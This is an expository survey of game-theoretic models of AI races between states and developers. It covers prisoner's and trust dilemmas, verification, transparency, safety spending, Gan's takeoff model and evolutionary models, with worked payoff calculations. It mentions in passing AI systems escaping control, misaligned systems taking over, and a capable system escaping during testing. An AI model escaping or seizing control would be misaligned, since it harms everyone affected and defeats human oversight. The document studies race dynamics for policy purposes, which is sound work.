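Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether fear of losing control could stop two states from racing to superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses, and the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap Δ is the size of the leading state's lead. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
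- The cost of lost control *C* falls on both states. Each gets −*C* if the winner's system escapes control.
- The uncertainty σ reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and never loses control. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, it loses control 15% of the time. Roussel and colleagues take this figure from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on this scale.

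Precautions again slow development. A state that races against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to its lead, the difference between the two safety levels. With a total lead of *L*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*L*/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. This logistic function is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% for equal rivals and approaches 100% as the lead grows. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the race to superintelligence, but safely.

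Consider equal rivals, A and B, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If only A races, its lead is 0.15 and it wins with probability 0.818. Its average payoff is then 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), since losing safely brings 0. The other two cases follow in the same way:

| A's payoff | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.123*C* |
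| **A races** | 0.695 − 0.123*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If B pauses, A does better to pause when *C* is above 1.59, because the payoff from pausing, 0.5, then exceeds the payoff from racing, 0.695 − 0.123*C*. Above that threshold, a mutual pause is an equilibrium. If B races, A does better to pause only when *C* is above 8.86. At the lower threshold, the gap in payoff between being dominated by the rival and losing control is about 1.6 times the gap between winning and being dominated.

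The second threshold is so much higher because pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, while it cuts A's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. One state's pause is therefore far from sufficient in this model.

### Four worlds

The two thresholds, worked out separately for the leader and the follower, divide the possible situations into what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. These examples keep *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1:

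| World | Example | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Δ = 0, *C* = 1 | Race | Race |
| Trust | Δ = 0, *C* = 4 | Pause | Race |
| Safe harmony | Δ = 0, *C* = 10 | Pause | Pause |
| Subversion | Δ = 0.2, *C* = 2 | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races |

The preemption example is a prisoner's dilemma and the trust example is a trust dilemma. In safe harmony, each state is so afraid of losing control that it pauses even if the other doesn't.

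Subversion requires a gap between the leader and the follower. With Δ = 0.2, the follower wins 12% of the time if both pause, but 38% of the time if it races while the leader pauses. Racing raises its average payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, despite the risk. The leader's head start is large enough that it still prefers to pause, which allows the follower to gain by racing.

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes pausing easier. For equal rivals, lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then gives a less reliable advantage.

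### The same measure in different worlds

Better verification, such as inspections of data centres, has no effect by itself in the preemption example, because A gets 0.57 by racing and only 0.5 by pausing even if it is certain that B is pausing. In the trust example, A should pause if it is more than 31% confident that B will. Inspections that raised both states' confidence from 20% to 90% would therefore be enough for both to pause, without a penalty or any other change to the payoffs. In safe harmony, the states would pause without inspections. In subversion, inspections would assure the follower that the leader is pausing, which is when the follower does better by racing.

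Verification can still be part of a solution in the preemption world. A penalty worth more than 0.08 for racing would make a mutual pause stable there, but punishment works only if countries can tell that a rival is not cooperating, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. By the three tests, verification is tipping in the trust example, while in the preemption example it may be necessary but is not enough.

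The effects of other measures vary in the same way. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to lower *W* to 0.65, the follower in the subversion example would prefer to pause. In the preemption example, the same sharing would turn the game into a trust dilemma, in which the states would still need confidence in each other.

Technical progress on safety can lower or raise the chance of catastrophe. For equal rivals with *C* = 2, a mutual pause is an equilibrium if racing carries a 15% risk. If better techniques cut that risk to 5%, a state facing a pausing rival gets 0.53 by racing and 0.5 by pausing, so the mutual pause is no longer an equilibrium. The new techniques cut the chance of catastrophe by two thirds if the states would have raced anyway, but raise it from zero to 5% if they would otherwise have paused.

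Inspections can also reveal too much. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually become less careful when they know who is ahead. To trust each other, teams need to know only whether the other side is keeping its promise, but inspections of data centres could easily show who is ahead as well. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose work on arms control Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss in *The Manhattan Trap*, see a similar trade-off. States need enough transparency to trust a treaty, but not so much that it endangers their security. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare.

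### The dispute over which game it is

Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any state worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also see that a lag of months could become permanent. He argued that breaking out of the treaty would be too easy, and that each side would fear the other was about to do it.

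The commentator Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build and keep for retaliation. Ash thinks that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. On this view, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes at length, restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

The philosophy teacher who wrote that essay replies with a simpler model than Roussel's. Nothing happens if neither side builds. A side that builds alone wins an amount *V* with probability 1 − *p* and suffers doom, a loss of *D*, with probability *p*. Building against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pD*, so the game becomes a trust dilemma once *p* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*). Ash's 50% is correct if doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom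 is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include the harm of losing the race, so the fear of being dominated cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

This model and Roussel's roughly agree when put on the same scale. With a 15% risk, mutual restraint is stable when Roussel's *C* is above 2.33 under the essay's rule and above 1.59 in Roussel's own model. The whole difference arises because a lone builder always wins in the essay's model, whereas Roussel and colleagues give the paused rival an 18% chance of winning.

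One reader objected that the gains from winning could be as large as the losses from doom. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, for example, may see it as the difference between dying and living almost forever. This would raise the threshold towards Ash's figure. The reader also noted that a rival who won would probably not destroy the losing side, which makes losing less frightening than people who favour racing suggest.

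Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these premises make a race disastrous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the system was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. Because states fear all three dangers, they would prefer mutual restraint to winning and would race only if they expected others to.

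In their example, the decision to build depends heavily on expectations. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. But inspections that reduced the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision. The inspections needn't be perfect, because the confidence each side needs falls as the danger grows. In Roussel's model with equal rivals, it falls from 79% at *C* = 2 to 31% at *C* = 4.

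Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that differ from ordinary civilian ones. They concede that inspections would be harder if training were dispersed or used much less computing power, two possibilities that worry Arnold.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, because AI development could lead to several largely independent catastrophes. These include misaligned systems taking over, people misusing aligned ones, preventive war, a gradual breakdown of institutions and a voluntary transfer of power to machines.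 Solving alignment would directly prevent only the takeover by misaligned systems.

The number of risks makes a large difference. If each of the five has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 23%. If racing doubles each to 10%, that chance rises to 41%, and even perfect alignment would lower it only to 34%.

They also think that racing undermines the research meant to make AI safe. A test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems.

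Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reduce the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1. This alone doesn't change the game, because racing is still dominant. The payoff of 4 for racing alone matters more. They doubt that the winner could dominate a rival that is only slightly behind, and a lone racer also risks most of the five catastrophes. If these considerations bring the 4 below 3, the payoff for mutual restraint, the game becomes a trust dilemma. They also argue that a state can influence its rival's choice. Even if racing is the right response to a rival that is certain to race, a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so.

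Abraham and colleagues work out when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma and when two countries can sustain a normal pace. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one comes first with probability *x*, which is below the 0.5 it would have if neither accelerated. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to a normal pace therefore changes a country's payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, this is 2 − *c*. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2. If *c* is above 2, they can sustain a normal pace as long as each trusts the other.

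In their model, no loss *c* is large enough to make a country hold back alone. If its rival accelerates, the country suffers *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a harsher result: players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because coming second is so bad that waiting loses its value. Roussel and colleagues do find a point at which pausing alone is rational, but only because they assume that a paused state sometimes wins and so prevents the catastrophe.

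The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad losing control would be, how much the winner would gain, and how much one side's restraint would lower the risk if the other raced. The arguments for a trust dilemma show that rivalry doesn't automatically lead to racing, but not that Washington and Beijing currently see these quantities in a way that would let them stop.

### What the models leave out

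Most of these models have two players, although Armstrong's can include more teams and Bueno de Mesquita's more firms. Roussel and colleagues defend the simplification because few states have the computing power and talent, but they expect extra players to leave less room for a pause. States are not single actors. An American president, for example, faces an election every four years and may choose a policy that helps to win it, even if it harms the country's long-term interest.

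The players also have only two options. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third, in which a state continues development but spends more on safety. This is close to what developers mean by pacing, and it might be the best choice under some conditions. They also assume that the race ends when one state builds superintelligence. But the loser might later build its own, which would add to the risk and might change whether either side wanted to pause.

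Payoffs stay fixed throughout, although the result is sensitive to them. In the worked example, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state because one of them still wins safely later. If the pause became permanent and states valued it at only 0.25, *C* would have to exceed 3.6 instead of 1.59. Payoffs can also change as a race goes on, and players can respond to what others have done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

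The models also take perceptions as given and assume that both sides share them. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts *C* at 1 and the other puts it at 4. The less worried state races whatever its rival does, so the more worried one does better to race too. Evidence could turn preemption into trust only if it convinced both states, and each would then still need some assurance about the other.

*The Selfish Moratorium* (Roussel et al., Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven) concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. But it argues that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and official declarations since 2023. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but it doesn't show how much worse either government considers losing control than losing the race, which the model's predictions depend on.

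## Models of a race that unfolds over time

In the models so far, each player chooses once and sees the others' choices too late to respond. Real developers watch one another and can speed up or slow down at any time. This weakens the main temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff of 4 for racing while the rival paces. If the rival notices quickly and starts racing too, the developer that raced first gets that payoff only briefly. Whether both keep pacing then depends on how dangerous racing is, how soon each developer sees what the other is doing, and what each expects the other to do next.

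### Only racing, only pacing, or either

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two developers choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safe level of capability, which reflects alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable developer is at or below this level. Above it, both developers face a risk that can grow as the gap between the leader's capability and the safe level widens. A disaster would permanently end both developers' profits.

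Each developer's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, staying exactly at the safe level, profits grow at *g*(α − β). A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at a rate *k* and is discounted at a rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*). A constant hazard *h* works like extra discounting, because the stream may end at any time. For two developers who start level with each other at the safe level, the two options are therefore worth:

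- both pace: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- both race: 1/(*r* + *h* − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *h*, the hazard from racing, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth from racing. If the safe level rises at half of full speed and profits grow by 10% a year when both race, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% a year. Where the hazard rises with distance from the safe level, *h* is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does.

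Whether pacing can last depends on the same condition. Suppose each developer paces as long as the other does, and races forever once the other breaks away. Because the rival responds at once, a developer that breaks away gets only the value of joint racing, which is no better than pacing if the hazard is 5% or more. Below 5%, joint racing is worth more than pacing, and a developer can always secure at least that value by going at full speed, so the threat of a race will not keep it pacing.

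Racing can also be self-sustaining. Suppose a developer has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader paced alone, it would avoid all danger until the rival caught up, but its profits would grow at *g*α − β instead of α − β. It prefers to race as long as the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α. This second threshold is 15% a year if α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

With these invented numbers, only racing is stable when the yearly hazard is below 5%, both racing and pacing are stable between 5% and 15%, and only pacing is stable above 15%. Two developers facing a hazard of 4% would race, even though they would have a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. In this model they care only about profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards.

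Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on expectations, as in the trust dilemma. In one worked example, a leader slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, the danger is gone for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. The payoffs and the technology are the same in both cases, so a measure that changed the leader's expectations could tip the outcome here, but it would achieve nothing at a hazard of 4%.

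Even where pacing is stable, developers do not always reach it. Models above the safe level remain dangerous during a pause, and the further the frontier has moved beyond that level, the longer a pause must last. Once the gap is large enough, the leader prefers to race forever. An agreement could therefore work if made early in the race but fail if made later.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the extra growth from racing may be much larger than 5 percentage points a year. Revenue growth like Anthropic's in 2026 is not profit growth and cannot last. But while developers expect growth anywhere near that rate, only a very high hazard would give them a commercial reason to slow down.

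### Faster safety research

Speeding up safety research raises *g*, which in this model always favours pacing. Whether it can rule out racing depends on how the hazard behaves just above the safe level.

If the hazard jumps to a constant value as soon as the frontier passes the safe level, faster safety research can tip developers from racing to pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two thresholds from 5% and 15% to 1% and 3%. Developers facing a hazard of 4% would then go from a situation where only racing is stable to one where only pacing is.

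If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous because racing developers pull ahead of the safe level more slowly. But the extra profit from racing shrinks at the same rate, so the balance between the two settles at a fixed value. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15%, racing stays an equilibrium if the hazard rises by less than about 1.5 percentage points for each year's worth of progress beyond the safe level. Safety research that matched the frontier's top speed would be sufficient, since racing developers would then never go beyond the safe level, but the model excludes this case by assumption.

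### Progress that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also covers models that developers keep in house. It assumes that rivals see a developer's progress only after a fixed delay, when the developer releases the result. A developer that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can no longer erase, even by racing in response.

With a constant hazard and the same numbers as before, the paper's formula gives these results:

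| Annual hazard above the safe level | Stable patterns if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Only racing | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 1 year |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 5.8 years |
| 20% | Only pacing | Any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is only just high enough for pacing. As one remedy, the paper suggests placing an evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, inside each company to track its unreleased work. This would tip the outcome to pacing if the hazard were 6% and developers could otherwise hide their progress for two years. It would make no difference at 4% or 20%.

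This version of the model also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody. The second assumption is optimistic, since a capable system can escape or cause harm during testing. Developers who keep such a system secret therefore hide some of the danger as well as some of the progress.

### What makes developers hurry

These results show which patterns are stable, but not how much a given measure would reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this reduction for a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

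In Gan's model, three developers each divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months, and research gets faster as models improve. Danger comes both from having a powerful model in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Accumulated safety knowledge reduces both dangers. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also leaves everyone exposed to existing models for longer. It is therefore worthwhile only if safety research makes some progress. Without that progress, delay would only add exposure, and in the calibration even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

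Gan measures the value of one more month of delay by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. Developers keep slowing down until the benefit of another month no longer outweighs the drawbacks, which depend on who is deciding.

Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff, the only loss from a month of delay is the 0.25% discount for waiting. The rule therefore slows everyone down until another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by less than 0.25 percentage points.

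A developer deciding alone also considers its chance of winning the race. Gan assumes that one winner takes half of the industry's eventual value and that a head start improves the odds of winning. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, instead of one in three. In equilibrium, arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%, with about 2.5% coming from better odds and 0.25% from not waiting.

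The developer also ignores most of the danger it creates, an effect called the hazard externality. With three developers, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so it accepts a month's delay only if the total hazard falls by three times 2.75 points, or about 8.3 points. That is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

### Gan's comparison of measures

The table gives the results for the main measures. The takeoff times in the second and third rows follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

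| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer almost stops, the others respond | 35% (the others) | 20 months (the others) | 57% |
| All must spend 25% on safety, but may race | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Two developers race instead of three | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
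| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A limit that one developer adopts alone achieves about a quarter of what it would achieve if it bound every developer. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. A credible commitment by one firm also slowed its rivals in the Chicago model of a fragmented industry, but in the present model the response is too weak to replace a common rule.

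More safety spending helps, though developers use part of the gain to go faster. When all three developers must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise their research share to the remaining 75%, and the takeoff gets shorter. The risk still falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1%.

Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Audits may lead developers to take more care, but each developer still gains as much by getting ahead, so audits alone do not slow the race. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but developers would respond by racing faster, which would bring it to 66%. Gan does not model the auditing itself, so these figures do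 not account for any dangerous releases that auditors might prevent.

Under the common rule, the risk is 5.8%, but capability research almost stops and the takeoff lasts more than four years longer, which few governments would accept. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the risk is 47%, only slightly lower than with more safety spending alone. In this model, a short slowdown therefore reduces risk about as much as a large safety budget, and neither is close to sufficient.

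The pessimism about voluntary pledges depends partly on the simplifying assumption that each developer chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can respond when a rival breaks its word. Under that assumption, a pledge by all three to limit their pace would collapse, because each would gain by speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same pledge can hold if the hazard is high enough and cheating is detected quickly. Audits might then affect speed after all, by letting developers see what their rivals are doing. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

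### If everyone published everything

The most surprising result in Gan's model is that openness slows the race. If every developer publishes all its capability findings at once, all three work from one shared frontier and slow to the pace of the common rule.

Once the three developers share a frontier, none can get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry for the prize. The hazard externality disappears too. If one developer does a little more research, the shared frontier moves a third as far as it would if all three did, so everyone's arrival comes forward by a third as much and total hazard rises by a third as much. Each developer therefore weighs earlier arrival against hazard in the same proportion as under a common rule, and average research falls to 0.06% of computing power. Removing only the prize, with each developer keeping its own frontier, would leave it at 0.33%.

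The result describes an ideal that does not resemble current practice. If developers published with a delay, each would keep a head start for the length of the delay. If they also did private research, they would again have a reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A rule that limited publication to domestic companies would need a way to keep the findings from leaking abroad.

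A developer that published alone would give away its lead, so openness would itself have to be a rule for all developers. Gan also interprets the danger as misaligned AI, which excludes harm from people who misuse published methods. The result therefore gives little support to the open-weight models of 2026, whose publishers release the weights of particular models while the leading developers keep their best findings to themselves.

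### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of developers and the 40% risk that the group expects under a strict safety regime come from the same example. Gan assumes other inputs, including the growth of computing power, the 5% spent on safety and the size of the prize. The 69 months and the 5.8% are results that depend on these inputs.

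Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and sets how strongly speed affects the prize so that the model reproduces this figure. The waiting cost and the hazard externality explain little of the haste in the baseline, so the prize has to account for the rest. The finding that the prize explains most of the haste is therefore not independent of this assumption.

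The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize also depends on which force is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing the hazard externality first leaves only 39% of the gap to attribute to the prize. The two forces multiply each other's effects. Developers would spend 0.33% on research without the prize and 3.1% without the externality, but they spend 50% when both are present.

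The fit fails in several cases. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of the prize makes spending 50% on research an equilibrium. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so getting through it quickly reduces exposure more. If Gan keeps the prize at its baseline strength, developers race even harder, spending 95% on research when the takeoff takes 9 or 12 months at the standard speed.

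The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the waiting cost and the externality then push developers beyond 50% without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, which are below this threshold. Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates, and reports a case where it is 25%, lower than in the baseline. In that case, the common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%, and the prize explains 44% of the gap on average over the two orders, compared with 65% in the baseline.

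The direction of the main results is more robust than their size. A rule that binds everyone does better than one developer's restraint in every version Gan reports, but the exact percentages mostly reflect one group's scenario.

### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

In both of these models, greater danger gives developers more reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion for two players who are already deep in a race to deploy AGI.

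The first to deploy pays an investment cost of, say, 1. With probability 0.8 the system is safe and the leader receives its full value. With probability 0.2 it causes a catastrophe that costs each player 20. The follower receives nothing if the system is safe, and suffers the same catastrophe if it isn't. If a safe system is worth 3, the average payoffs are:

- leader: 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −2.6
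- follower: −0.2 × 20 = −4

Leading is better by 1.4. If the loss from the catastrophe were 200 instead of 20, the payoffs would be −38.6 and −40, and leading would still be better by 1.4, because the loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

A player therefore wants to deploy first whenever the system is worth more than 1.25, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 6.25. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Raising the cost of the catastrophe to 200 moves the top of this range to 51.25 but leaves the bottom at 1.25.

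The race gets worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player expects its own system to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Deploying first then seems to that player to lower everyone's risk, which adds 0.1 × 20, or 2, to the benefit of leading. This is more than the investment cost, so the player would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. A "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes people take the danger more seriously, would make such players hurry more.

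The paper considers two measures that change the comparison. One is a large deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a deposit of 5 would double the value at which deploying first is worthwhile, from 1.25 to 2.5. To make the leader as cautious as a planner who cared about both players, the deposit would have to be 40, twice the loss each player would suffer in the catastrophe. For a global catastrophe, no company or state could pay a deposit that large. The other is sharing the prize. If the follower received 44% of the value of a safe system, the leader would wait as long as the planner would. A warning shot could still be tipping indirectly, if it led governments to adopt one of these measures.

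The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival deploys if the player doesn't, which is why the follower's payoff is −4. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than −2.6. The paper leaves this option out on the grounds that the race is already under way and each side expects the other to keep accelerating. So it matters whether one side's restraint can change the other's plans.

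### Stopping where rivals can see it

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that one firm's restraint can be decisive if its rival sees it in time. In the model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so if both stop, the risk ends while profits continue.

The argument works backwards from a firm whose rival has already stopped. At some level of technology, the danger of going further outweighs the profit even for this firm, which would be alone at the frontier. If both firms reach that level and one stops, the other sees this and prefers to stop too. Because each firm can predict this response, neither goes beyond that level in any equilibrium. A higher hazard lowers that level, so the size of the danger matters again.

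Even with perfect visibility, competition for customers can make disaster likely before the firms reach the ceiling and stop. In one of the paper's examples, each firm's profit depends on its own technology and its share of the market. If the two firms always split the market evenly, the ceiling is at 1.0 units of time and the chance of disaster before reaching it is 22%. If the more advanced firm wins a larger share, the ceiling moves to 3.5 and the chance of disaster by then is 78%.

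If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard is so high that disaster would end a race after one unit of time on average, yet endless racing is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 units to learn of a stop. With a shorter delay, the race always ends, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so both delay stopping and go somewhat past the ceiling. They go less far past it as the delay gets shorter.

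The model may be too optimistic about what stopping achieves. Fudenberg and Koh note that if a dangerous technology stays dangerous after development ends, a firm considers only the additional risk of going further. A severe but constant hazard would then not deter any firm from continuing, because firms would face it whether or not they stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also expect different results if firms can resume after stopping. The threat to resume could support an earlier stop, but it could also keep a race going past the ceiling.

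### When transparency helps and when it harms

Transparency makes restraint easier in these models, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it usually raises the risk. One reason is that teams in that model choose only once, so a team that learns its runner-up is close can use the information only to decide how many precautions to drop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that teams in such a race cannot observe a rival's move and respond to it. When players move repeatedly, they can use information about a rival's conduct to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

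The kind of information matters too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is ahead, while *Racing to Ruin* is about learning whether a rival has stopped. Developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also see each other's positions, but this knowledge does less harm because the hazard depends only on the leader. A trailing developer can catch up without adding to the danger, unlike a trailing team in Armstrong and colleagues' model that cuts its precautions.

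*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests the effect of monitoring may reverse as a race goes on. If monitoring shows that a rival is still years from deployment, a player can take its time over safety. If it shows that the rival is about to deploy, the player may rush out an unsafe system first. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that coming second is not a disaster.

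Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can both help and hinder cooperation when each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop, whatever it sees. Both firms may stop on an agreed date, or one may stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, since a reasonable rival responds sooner. But it makes an agreed date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped. When news is slow, waiting for that confirmation takes too long to be worthwhile.

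In one example, a firm that sees only an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable can still stop on an agreed date if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.6, going first is worthwhile and cooperation becomes possible again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement, while a large one could be much better.

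With these numbers, the harmful range exists only if the chance that the rival is reasonable is between about 7% and 12%. Firms that trust each other more than that lose nothing from better monitoring. Below about 5%, no monitoring is fast enough to make cooperation possible. These percentages are low because racing is extremely dangerous in this example, so even a small chance of cooperation is worth the risk. If racing were less dangerous, firms would need more trust to cooperate.

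## Evolutionary and complex-systems models with many kinds of actors

The models discussed so far have a few players, nearly always developers or states, who choose their best option from known payoffs. But regulators, users and journalists also influence how AI develops, and many actors copy what seems to work for others. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour, models this kind of imitation.

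In these models, members of a population follow different strategies and earn payoffs by playing a game with one another. From time to time, one member compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. In most of the models below, the probability of switching is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the other member's payoff minus its own and β sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. With β = 0.1, a member copies an equally successful one half the time, and one that earns 10 more 73% of the time. Occasionally a member tries a strategy at random. Modellers work out which strategies most of the population follows in the long run.

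In a trust dilemma, copying helps determine which of the two equilibria a population reaches. A large population usually ends up with the strategy that does better against an opponent equally likely to play either one.

### A race with a prize at the end

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model pairs of developers who compete to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. Each takes every precaution, takes none, or starts carefully and then copies its rival's last move. The race has these parameters:

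- A prize *B* goes to whoever first completes *W* steps. Developers who finish together share it.
- Each step also brings an income *b* from existing products, which the two divide in proportion to their speed.
- Precautions cost *c* per step, and a developer that skips them works *s* times as fast.
- A developer that always skips them suffers a setback with probability *p* and loses everything it has gained.
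- At each step there is some chance that a racing developer's conduct comes to light, which costs it that step's income.

In their main examples, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and the prize *B* is 10,000. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step and product income hardly matters. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step and developers depend on product income.

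When the prize is near, the payoffs are roughly as follows, in units of half the prize per step:

| Developer's payoff | Rival takes precautions | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes precautions** | 1 | 0 |
| **Races** | 3(1 − *p*) | 1.5(1 − *p*) |

Two careful developers do better than two racing ones if 1.5(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means that *p*, the chance of a setback, is above 33%. Copying favours precautions only if they do better than racing against an opponent equally likely to take precautions or race. The average payoff is then 0.5 for precautions and 2.25(1 − *p*) for racing, so *p* must be above 78%. For any speed *s*, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

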